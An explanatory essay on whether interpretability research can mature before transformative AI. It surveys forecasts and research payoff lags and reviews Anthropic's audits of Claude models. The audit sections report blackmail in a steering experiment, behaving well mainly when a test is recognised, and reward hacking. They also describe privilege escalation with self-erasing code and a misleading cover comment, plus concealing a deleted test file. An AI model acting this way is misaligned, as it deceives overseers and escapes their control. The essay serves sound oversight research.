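# Whether open-ended interpretability science can pay off before transformative AI

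## What is open-ended interpretability science, and why would a deadline matter to it?

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its behaviour, usually by examining its internal workings. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years researchers could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, with something like an MRI scan for models. Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has made interpretability central to its work since its founding. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his estimates, the scan would be ready between 2030 and 2035, so the powerful systems could exist three to nine years before it.

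Amodei concluded that the field should hurry, and Anthropic set itself a target for 2027. Others draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same gap. They think that if slow science cannot produce useful results in time, researchers should drop it for work that can produce them sooner.

The problem exists because developers do not write a neural network's behaviour by hand. They design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, the network's weights, until the network does its task well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities, notes that developers need not understand the resulting mechanisms, and in almost all cases do not. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour through its weights and through its activations,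 the numbers it computes for a particular input.

### What researchers look at inside a network

Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. A 2026 explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten uses the example of a network with three neurons, whose average activations over many texts about cats might be [0.8, 0, 0.35]. A real model has thousands of such numbers at each layer.

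A *feature* is a pattern of activations that stands for one concept. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and when it strengthened that feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers usually assume that a feature is a direction in the space of activations, and that moving further along the direction means more of the concept. Sharkey and colleagues report that the strongest version of this assumption, that every concept works this way, is false for some models.

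Researchers initially hoped that each neuron would represent one concept. Some neurons in image models did, including a car detector that responded to wheels in the lower part of the picture. But most neurons in language models respond to a mix of unrelated things. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a combination of neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so there is no gain at this size, but a hundred neurons form 4,950. Superposition works because most concepts are absent from most inputs. "Cat" and "bread" share neuron 2, but this causes confusion only when both appear at once.

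A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo the packing. It turns the activations *x* into a much longer list of numbers *f*, nearly all of them zero, and then approximates *x* as a sum, *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is a direction learned in training. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and having many nonzero entries in *f*. Researchers hope that these two penalties together will make each *d* stand for a single concept. One feature Anthropic recovered this way stands for "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating".

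A *circuit* is a set of features that act on one another to carry out a step of the model's computation. When Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with a "capital" feature activates an "Austin" feature.

Two further tools start from a concept the researcher already has in mind. To build a *probe*, the researcher collects activations from texts that involve the concept, computes a direction *w* from them, and scores new activations *x* by how far they point along *w* (*w*·*x*). Anthropic built a probe for whether its model Claude Mythos Preview recognised that it was being tested, and got a positive reading between 8% and 17% of the time. A *steering vector* is a direction *v* used to change the model's behaviour. The researcher replaces *x* with *x* + α*v* while the model runs, where α sets the strength.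 In one Anthropic experiment, the model had an opportunity to blackmail an employee who was about to cripple it. Adding a "desperation" vector made blackmail more likely, and adding a "calm" vector made the model more likely to accept being crippled.

### Open-ended, ambitious and task-directed research

Open-ended research is guided by curiosity about how networks work, with no application fixed in advance. In a well-known case, researchers analyzed a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, even though nobody needed a new way to add. They found that it used a Fourier transform, which breaks signals into waves, instead of carrying digits as a person would.

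Researchers choose and judge task-directed research by whether it helps with a stated practical problem. Google DeepMind's team calls its version "pragmatic interpretability". The Mythos probe is a fair example, because Anthropic wanted to know whether its safety tests were measuring how the model ordinarily behaves or how it behaves when tested. When the concern is future models, researchers need a *proxy task*, something they can measure on today's models that stands in for the later goal.

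Ambitious interpretability aims at a full or nearly full account of how a network works. "Ambitious" describes how much of the network a researcher hopes to explain, not how they chose the project, though people often use it to mean "open-ended". An ambitious project can have very firm metrics. For example, researchers can replace a model's true activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Sharkey and colleagues cite a discouraging result from such a test on GPT-4, in which the patched model, using a dictionary of 16 million features, did only about as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power.

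Work driven by curiosity can also lead to applications. Researchers brought sparse autoencoders into the field to learn what was packed into superposition, and Anthropic later used one to investigate why Mythos sometimes tried to hack its way to extra permissions on the computer it was running on. So the categories overlap a good deal. A deadline is the biggest problem for work that is both open-ended and ambitious, because that work has the furthest to go and no planned intermediate use.

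### The argument from the deadline

The case against doing that work now is short:

1. Fundamental interpretability needs many more years before people can rely on it.
2. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, may be only a few years off.
3. So the work will not be ready when it matters.

There is good reason to think that open-ended interpretability science will take many years. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues judged that the field was still far from satisfactory progress on most of its goals. Sparse autoencoders are built to find features, but the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature. The autoencoders also describe a model's activations, while the weights that do the computing remain largely unexplained. And the features they find depend on their training data. Autoencoders trained on general text usually lack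 a good feature for refusing harmful requests, whereas those trained on chat transcripts have one.

By the time of Amodei's essay, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might hold a billion or more concepts. Anthropic's researchers had traced a small number of circuits by hand and expected there to be millions.

Even a correctly labelled feature can mislead someone who tries to use it. When Anthropic suppressed the Mythos features for "security risk" and "unsafe code pattern", the model behaved more aggressively. According to Astral Codex Ten, those features had been part of thoughts like "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it". The blog also describes the field going from high excitement in 2023 to confusion by 2024 and 2025, as different teams mapped the same model differently and practical uses such as lie detection generally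 failed to beat simpler methods.

None of this settles the argument, which can break in three places.

Amodei estimates that a sophisticated, reliable diagnostic will take five to ten years. This is an experienced person's guess, and he doesn't show how he derived it. Partial tools may be useful long before then. Amodei says the race between interpretability and model intelligence is "not an all-or-nothing matter", and he describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some of them with help from interpretability tools.

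The estimate of "many years" assumes that research continues at the speed of human researchers. If AI systems can do much of the work, the same research takes fewer years, and some researchers argue that the deadline then no longer matters at all.

The conclusion is convincing only if understanding that comes after transformative AI is of little use. Understanding can affect critical deployment decisions, which are hard-to-reverse or irreversible choices about training, using or releasing an AI system, or giving it authority. Some of these decisions may come before a forecaster's date for transformative AI, such as a company's decision to let AI systems design their successors. Others may come years after that date.

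### Current forecasts

No forecaster below predicts "transformative AI" in exactly the sense just given. Each has picked a milestone that seemed easier to pin down.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has some of the shortest timelines. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. All of the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

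Their largest reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic's recent AI progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues interpreted this as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been under 4% in their most aggressive model.

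Not everyone who took the METR report seriously went as far. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under". Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the extrapolations themselves. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing that the AI used there handles far shorter tasks than the benchmark trends imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at an 80% success rate in OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would predict.

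The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much longer timelines from a panel surveyed between 20 April and 11 May. The panel forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) under a demanding definition. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, give a median year of 2047.

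Forecasts of AGI also come from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the Metaculus definition of AGI is too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI, and too loose because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. The site's forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI.

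Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%. The report gives no definition of AGI with the figure, so it is hard to compare with other forecasts.

### Why one median date is a poor guide

It is hard to plan a research career around any one of these medians, partly because questions that sound almost the same can produce very different dates. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the latest AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, reports that respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. For the automation of every occupation, they gave 2098. The survey's organisers are not sure why the 56-year gap is so large. The researchers answered in December 2024, so the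 numbers were more than 18 months old on publication.

A median may carry a condition that falls away when people repeat it. The institute's 2050 holds only if its panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. Multiplying through by the 80% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039. (Multiplying medians from a panel is crude, but it gives the right order of size.)

Median forecasts also change faster than research programmes do, so a team that re-planned around each change would get little else done. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved one author's median for a closely related milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026)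 reported only slightly shorter timelines. In November, Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

Recent forecasting results are some evidence against the slower timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while AI experts were closer but still too slow. In the institute's own survey, for example, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. But company leaders erred slightly in the other direction, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

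A median date for transformative AI leaves out the spread of the forecast, which is what a planner needs most. Suppose a project needs eight years and would finish at the end of 2034, and two forecasters both give 2031 as their median. One is sure that the date lies between 2029 and 2033, which would leave the project no chance of finishing in time. The other puts a 35% chance on a date after 2034, which would give the project about one chance in three. The planner needs to know how likely transformative AI is to arrive after the research is done, and forecasters who share a median can disagree widely about that. A headline year also isn't always a median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the scenario stayed centred on 2027 because that was still the most likely single year for Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead forecaster, even though his median had already moved to 2028. Other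 members of the team had even later medians.

Whether Amodei's scan would arrive in time depends on which AGI forecasts are right. If it is ready by 2035, it very probably arrives before AGI on the institute's figures, but years too late on the AI Futures Project's. Which set of forecasts to trust is far from settled.

The date also depends partly on what people decide to do. Amodei argues that export controls on chips could give the United States a lead of a year or two, and that it could use part of that lead to improve interpretability. The November forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher assumes no large slowdown. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that politics and economics increasingly shape how AI goes, and that forecasters have a much worse record there than on technical progress. Zvi advises equally distrusting plans that need more time than 2027 allows and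 plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

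## How long does basic science usually take to become useful?

Amodei's five to ten years is one person's estimate for one kind of tool. Economists and medical researchers have measured similar delays in older sciences, where the outcomes are already known, and their averages range from about three years to about thirty. Much of that range comes from the different start and end points the studies use. Whether a finding becomes useful before a deadline depends on the payoff lag, the time between the finding and its first practical use. Hardly any studies have measured exactly that.

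### Measured lags

Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, came closest to answering this question. He asked research executives at 76 large American firms what share of the products and processes their firms introduced between 1975 and 1985 would have come at least a year later, or not at all, without recent academic research. They estimated about 11% of the products and 9% of the processes. These were first introduced commercially an average of seven years after the academic finding.

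Mansfield made two choices that shorten the lag he measured. When a product depended on several findings, he started the clock at the last one. He also counted research as recent only if it came within 15 years of the launch, so no lag in his data could be longer than that. The cap may not matter very much, since he cites an earlier dataset without one, covering innovations from 1953 to 1973, in which the lag averaged 7.2 years. The lag also seems to have become significantly shorter between 1986 and 1994, according to AcaWiki's *Academic research and industrial innovation*, a summary of Mansfield's follow-up on 77 firms.

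Adams (1990), in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, found a much longer lag because he measured a much later event, the effect of accumulated academic science on the productivity of manufacturing industries. That effect appeared roughly 20 years after the research. The lag was about 10 years for academic technology and about 30 for science that reached an industry through other industries. An invention has to spread through a good part of an industry before it changes the productivity figures, so somebody will usually have put the science to use years before Adams could detect its effect.

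The lag is much shorter when measured by citations in patent applications. The European Research Council looked at 6,671 projects funded between 2007 and 2016 and found that patent applications had cited 40% of them, on average 3.7 years after publication, according to Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023). But an application only shows that somebody hopes to use an idea. The average also leaves out slow cases, because a paper published in 2018 had at most five years to be cited before the report came out.

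*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* finds that science most commonly takes about three years to pass between universities, or between universities and firms. In a dataset of 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles, 80% of the articles with at least one citation connect forward to a patent, typically through a chain of two to four citations. At three years per citation, that chain would take six to twelve years. This estimate is rough, but it is close to Mansfield's figure and suggests that much of the delay comes from waiting for the research in between.

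Medicine looks slower still. In *Life cycle of translational research for medical interventions* (2008), Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues studied 32 treatments, each with at least one paper from 1990 to 2004 that claimed it worked and had at least 1,000 citations. They measured the time from when someone first described, isolated, synthesised or patented the treatment to the earliest such paper. The median was 24 years, and the middle half of the treatments took between 14 and 44, as quoted in *the life cycle of translational research* (2008), a post by a cancer researcher on the blog Respectful Insolence.

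That median mixes very different cases. Treatments whose claims held up had a median of about 17 years. Those that later studies contradicted or weakened had a median of 44, because substances such as vitamin E and oestrogens had been available for decades before anyone claimed large survival benefits for them. So part of the 24 years is the time it took people to make doubtful claims about old substances, which isn't what anyone means by a payoff lag. (People also often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach practice, but the studies behind that number measured different parts of the process.)

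### Working backwards from successes

Mansfield began with products on the market, and Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues began with famous treatments, so both samples exclude research that led nowhere. They show how long successful findings took to become useful, but not how likely a finding is to succeed.

Write *p* for the chance that a finding is ever useful, and *F*(*T*) for the share of useful findings that become useful within *T* years. The chance that a new finding pays off before a deadline *T* years away is then

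*p* × *F*(*T*).

Researchers who start from successes can estimate only *F*. Suppose one finding in 20 ever succeeds, and half of those successes arrive within 24 years. A finding's chance of paying off within 24 years is then 2.5%, though someone who knew only the median might think it was 50%.

To estimate *p*, researchers have to pick the findings first and then wait to see what comes of them. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) followed up 101 articles, published in six major basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly stated that a technology had new promise for treating or preventing disease. By October 2002, 27 of the technologies had reached a published randomised trial, and 19 of those had at least one trial with a favourable result. Five were licensed for clinical use, and doctors used only one of them extensively.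 A technology with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later.

These articles were unusually promising, so the figure for basic research in general is probably below 5%. But a basic finding can be useful without leading to a licence, for example by steering other scientists away from a drug that would have failed.

Starting from successes can distort the lags as well. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a blog post about the 32 treatments, objects that the 1,000-citation rule favours treatments for common or high-profile diseases. The list omits bone marrow transplantation, all gene tests and all the important monoclonal antibodies for cancer. It is hard to say whether including them would have raised or lowered the median lag. Selecting for success affects anecdotes most, including the AI researcher Richard Ngo's appeal to Newton and Darwin, whom people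 remember because they succeeded.

### Unpredictable as well as slow

Much of the case for open-ended research depends on the claim that nobody can tell in advance which findings will become useful. If funders could tell, and every useful finding took exactly 12 years to become useful, they could manage the delay by starting 12 years early and funding only those findings.

Some of the evidence comes from "sleeping beauties", papers that hardly anyone cites for years until, quite suddenly, many people do. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among 22 million papers spanning more than a century. For each paper they drew a straight line ℓ from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year. Then they added up how far the actual yearly citations *c* fell below the line:

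*B* = Σ (ℓₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ),

where the sum runs from publication to the peak. A paper with 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 citations in successive years follows its line and scores 0. A paper with 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8 scores 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. One physics paper from 1951, which took off only in 1994, scores 1,722.

Ke and colleagues found no gap between the scores of sleeping beauties and those of other papers. Most papers score low, and the rest range continuously up to the extreme cases. Many of the sleeping beauties became influential more than 50 years after publication, and the most extreme tended to do so in a discipline other than their own. Existing citation models cannot predict such late recognition, because in those models a paper attracts attention early or never does.

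Late recognition happens all along the scale, but it is unlikely for any particular neglected paper. Filippo Radicchi, one of Ke's co-authors, told Nature (2015) he would guess that a paper still uncited after ten years will stay uncited forever. Van Raan, who coined the term, reports in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) that the longer a paper has been in deep sleep, the less likely it is to wake, and that the chance falls rapidly.

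Applied research can also go unread for decades. In *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), van Raan and Winnink note that more than half of the sleeping beauties van Raan identified in earlier work on physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science were application-oriented.

If usefulness is this hard to foresee, aiming at it should help less than expected. Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) provide the best large test of this in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*. They followed 365,380 grants, nearly every one that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2007. Only 8.4% of the grants led directly to a patent, but 31% produced research that a private company's patent later cited. For patents on marketed drugs, the figures were under 1% and 5%.

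Li and colleagues compared basic grants with applied ones, using several rough definitions because there is no agreed one. Patents cited research from 35% of the grants that targeted a disease and 30% of those that didn't. Whether the research focused on patients made practically no difference. Even research that used simple organisms and targeted no disease was cited in patents almost as often as research on more complex animals.

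This is decent evidence against the view that curiosity-driven research is a luxury, and equally against the claim that basic research is far more productive in the end. But the evidence has two limitations. The NIH exists to improve health, so even its most basic grants probably cover a narrower range than open-ended science as a whole. Patent applicants also cite papers for legal reasons, without necessarily having used them.

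For someone facing a deadline, the timing matters more than the totals, because two kinds of research can be equally productive over 25 years while one is well behind after five. Li and colleagues think research without a disease target may take longer to yield drug patents. Research that doesn't focus on patients also seems to keep accumulating drug patents after patient-focused research has levelled off.

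### Why the average project is a poor guide to a field

Someone who checked ten of the 101 promising technologies at random would have had a 59% chance of picking none of the five that won a licence, and a 90% chance of missing the one in wide use. They would probably have concluded that the batch was worthless, even though a single treatment, if it is good enough, can repay the cost of a hundred failures.

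Suppose a field runs 100 projects at $1 million each. If 99 produce nothing and one produces $500 million of benefit, the typical project loses its whole $1 million, but the field returns five times its cost. Mansfield's figures are somewhat similar. Only about one new product in nine depended on recent academic research, but he estimated the social return on that research at 28% a year, using rough, deliberately cautious assumptions.

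People often defend open-ended science by pointing to its skewed returns. They are partly right, but the skew also makes this defence very hard to check. If each project has a 1% chance of a big success, a field of 100 projects will have no big successes 37% of the time. From the outside, that field looks the same as one with no prospects. A short record of disappointing projects or a single spectacular success is therefore only weak evidence about a field's prospects.

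When payoffs are skewed toward rare successes, the usual approach is to run many projects for a long time. A deadline makes this harder because it limits both how many projects a field can finish and how long it can wait for one that works.

### What carries over to interpretability

Much of what slows medicine down has no counterpart in interpretability. A company that trusts a new probe can run it on its own model the same day, without the human trials, regulatory approval and factory that a new drug needs. Experiments are also quick. A researcher with the weights can record every activation, change a single number and rerun the same input as many times as they like, which nobody can do with a brain.

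Interpretability researchers also tend to be close to the people who would use their work. Among the 101 technologies, the strongest predictor of clinical experiments was industry involvement in the original article, which was associated with roughly eightfold faster progress (plausible range three to nineteen). Companies presumably join the projects nearest to a product, so their involvement may not have caused all of that difference. Still, interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind work inside the companies whose models they study, which removes one slow step, handing the results to another organization.

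Mansfield's breakdown by industry gives a rough idea of how many years this would save. Drugs took 8.8 years on average, metals took 9.8, and instruments were quickest at 4.2. Information processing, which has no clinical trials, took 7.0, exactly the average across industries. The 15-year cap probably shortens the figure for drugs more than the others, and information processing in those years included a lot of manufactured hardware, so interpretability could well be faster, but the absence of trials clearly didn't bring the wait for information processing close to zero.

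Given this evidence, it would not be surprising if a tool's first real use came about four to seven years after the last finding it needs, and a gap of less than four years is quite possible. Under the shortest AI forecasts, seven years would be too long even if the last finding were published tomorrow.

The bigger uncertainty is how long the last finding will take to arrive. Some physics papers waited half a century to be widely cited, even though citing them required no regulatory approval or manufacturing. Ke and colleagues suggest that a "premature" topic can fail to catch on even when its authors are already eminent. One of their top examples of delayed recognition is the paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on a paradox in quantum mechanics. Interpretability may be premature in this sense, since it still has no satisfying definition of a feature. If the right concept doesn't exist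 yet, faster experiments will help only as far as they help somebody think of it.

Interpretability findings also go out of date faster than most medical ones. The human body was much the same in 2004 as in 1980, so a finding about it could wait 24 years and still apply to patients, but AI companies replace their leading models within months. Farming is a closer comparison, because *Research Lags Revisited*, on American agriculture, counts the destruction of knowledge and the abandonment of old innovations among the processes that link research to productivity. Researchers have to find a use for a detailed map of one model's features before the company retires that model, unless the next one is built in much the same way. Methods stay useful for longer, because researchers can train a new sparse autoencoder on each new model, but they then have to work out again what its features mean.

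## How long have interpretability findings taken to reach use?

Research on superposition took about three years to go from a puzzle about how networks store concepts to part of a published safety assessment. It got there through sparse autoencoders, which researchers adopted out of curiosity. A leading team outside Anthropic then spent much of a year testing them and was mostly disappointed. Anthropic now runs them on models before release.

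### Sparse autoencoders

Anthropic's founders moved from image models to language models in 2021. Amodei recalls that they quickly found simple mechanisms for copying and matching sequences, and a few neurons that each represented a single word or concept. Superposition made the other neurons hard to interpret, which held up the work for a while.

Anthropic researchers published a study of superposition in toy models in September 2022. The earliest papers on sparse autoencoders for language models cited in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) date from 2022 and 2023. The technique already existed in signal processing. By 2024 Anthropic had used it to extract 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. That is quick for basic science, but the features didn't yet solve anyone's problem. The version of the model that kept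 bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge showed that a feature could control behaviour, but it had no practical use.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would give a readable description of any activation. The team recounts in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it learned little about whether this hope was realistic in the six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper. It improved the standard score, which measures how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds activations with a given number of active features. But a perfect score was never likely, and nobody could say what a slightly better score was good for.

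The team learned much more by trying the autoencoders on tasks. It had predicted that a probe built from a few readable features would work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of text, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. The team then made the work a lower priority, as part of a broader change of strategy. It still considered autoencoders useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

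Autoencoders did better when researchers didn't yet know what to look for. Google DeepMind credits them with helping to discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a particular person or thing. It also credits them with extracting a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model for others to find. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder produces a long list of candidate concepts without anyone naming one first. Once a researcher knows which concept matters, a dataset built for that concept usually works better than an autoencoder.

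Anthropic kept developing the method. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included preliminary work on a new variant, the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

In September 2025 Anthropic published what it believed was the first pre-release audit of a frontier language model's internals. The audit appears in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model.

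Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 invented scenarios that each gave it a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of them, while Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none. But in more than 80% of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 also remarked that it seemed to be in a test, which makes the result weaker evidence that it would behave well in real use.

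To see what had changed, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of the model. They compared the features active early in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model into an assistant, with those active in the finished model. On these scenarios, a feature for fake or suspicious content had strengthened most, and a feature for machine-generated text was in the top ten. The researchers measured the features on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about tests can't have caused the increases.

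Next, the researchers tried to suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested. They chose ten autoencoder features and made four steering vectors, each from a single pair of short texts. In one pair, the first text described an AI being tested in a simulated conversation, and the second described an AI talking with a user. Subtracting the model's activations on the second text from those on the first gives a direction that should roughly represent "this is a test". The researchers then steered the model away from each direction as it worked through the scenarios.

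All fourteen directions made the model mention tests significantly less often. Some also made it misbehave. The highest rate was 8% to 9%, and most directions gave rates between 0% and 5%. The researchers also subtracted ten random autoencoder features, and the model never misbehaved.

Google DeepMind overstates this result when it says the steering vector revealed that Sonnet 4.5 did show misalignment at a rate of roughly 8%. The 8% is the highest result from fourteen attempts, and eight cases in 100 would be compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The figure is better read as the most misbehaviour Anthropic could produce this way on this test.

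A more serious problem is that subtracting the vector may have directly caused some of the misbehaviour. If *v* combines "this is a test" with "act ethically", subtracting it would weaken the model's ethics, and the model would misbehave more even if recognising tests had never affected its conduct. Anthropic cannot rule this out, though it considers it less likely because the paired texts don't mention good or bad behaviour. The random features control for a different possibility, that any sufficiently strong steering makes a model misbehave, but they do so imperfectly. Anthropic gave them the same size as the other autoencoder features, but it did not standardise the size of the vectors made from paired texts, and one of those vectors worked best.

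One scenario shows how hard the results are to interpret. The model normally refused to delete some incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When the researchers subtracted a "testing" vector, it did its routine work and then deleted the files, without the reasoning out loud that usually comes before such an action. The model may have originally refused because it silently recognised the test, or the steering may just have damaged its reasoning. Anthropic mentions both possibilities.

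In another test, with 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40%. In a test about financial crimes, steering left Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour at zero. So recognising tests probably explains some of Sonnet 4.5's improvement, but how much depends on the test.

The most effective method needed only two short texts and a subtraction. Researchers had spent years developing sparse autoencoders, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions for concepts, but the autoencoder features performed no better than this method. The features did help in other ways. Their growth over training was one of two reasons Anthropic made test recognition the main subject of the audit, and subtracting the feature for fake or suspicious content increased several kinds of bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations.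 But Anthropic would very likely have noticed the problem without an autoencoder, because the model was already stating in most scenarios that it was in a test.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Seven months later Anthropic was also using these tools during training, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April. The researchers picked out autoencoder features for concepts that worried them, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating). They regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged any in which such a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, automatic filters removed the harmless ones (a deception feature also responds to fiction about liars), and people read the most concerning groups.

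In one flagged transcript, Mythos searched the computer's files for the criteria it would be scored on, and found them. In another, a fault in the training scenario left it without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. As it did so, a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that it discovered this way. This is probably the clearest practical benefit so far from work that began as an attempt to understand superposition.

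The audit also covered rare cases in which early versions of Mythos concealed what they had done. One version, which lacked permission to edit some files, found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and designed the code to erase itself afterwards. In a comment in the code, it gave an innocent reason for the erasure, which was to keep later file comparisons clean. Features for strategic manipulation were active as it ran the clean-up.

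Anthropic also had a newer tool, an *activation verbalizer*, a copy of the model trained to describe an activation in ordinary English. It described the activation at the clean-up step as "cleanup to avoid detection". The researchers then used the verbalizer to look for signs that the model silently recognized tests in simulated conversations. They found clear signs of recognition, usually unspoken, in 7.6% of the model's turns and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. They found only seven cases in about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's everyday use of the model for programming. Anthropic's probe for the same purpose was fairly noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

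The audit left many questions unanswered. In one case, Mythos deleted a test file and didn't report it. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes), but the autoencoder showed no feature for graders. The researchers suspect the autoencoder was too small to have learned one. They also had trouble finding anything inside the model that explained why post-training had made some kinds of misbehaviour more common. In some cases they made more progress by searching the training data for telltale phrases.

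Steering could give confusing results too. In one transcript, Mythos searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Weakening a feature for unsafe and risky code reduced this searching, but so did strengthening it, because Mythos tried ordinary means in the first case and refused the task in the second.

Anthropic says it kept Mythos from general release mainly because of the model's hacking ability, which it had found by testing what the model could do. Interpretability changed what the company knew about the model's behaviour and how it trained the model, but there is no sign that it changed the release decision.

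These methods have since become fairly routine. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic uses interpretability to argue that the model is aware that its reckless actions break rules as it takes them. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour so far.

### Natural language autoencoders

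Anthropic published the method behind its verbalizer in May 2026, after it had already used it in two audits. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, pair the verbalizer with a second network, the reconstructor, which has to recover the original activation from the English text alone. If *h* is the activation, *z* the verbalizer's text and *R*(*z*) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

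‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖².

The researchers reason that a description good enough to rebuild an activation must contain much of the information in it. They measure success as the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions capture, so always guessing the average activation would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their systems scored 0.3 to 0.4 after a first stage of training on written summaries of text, and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

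The formula doesn't require *z* to be true or even readable, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points. The scores fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

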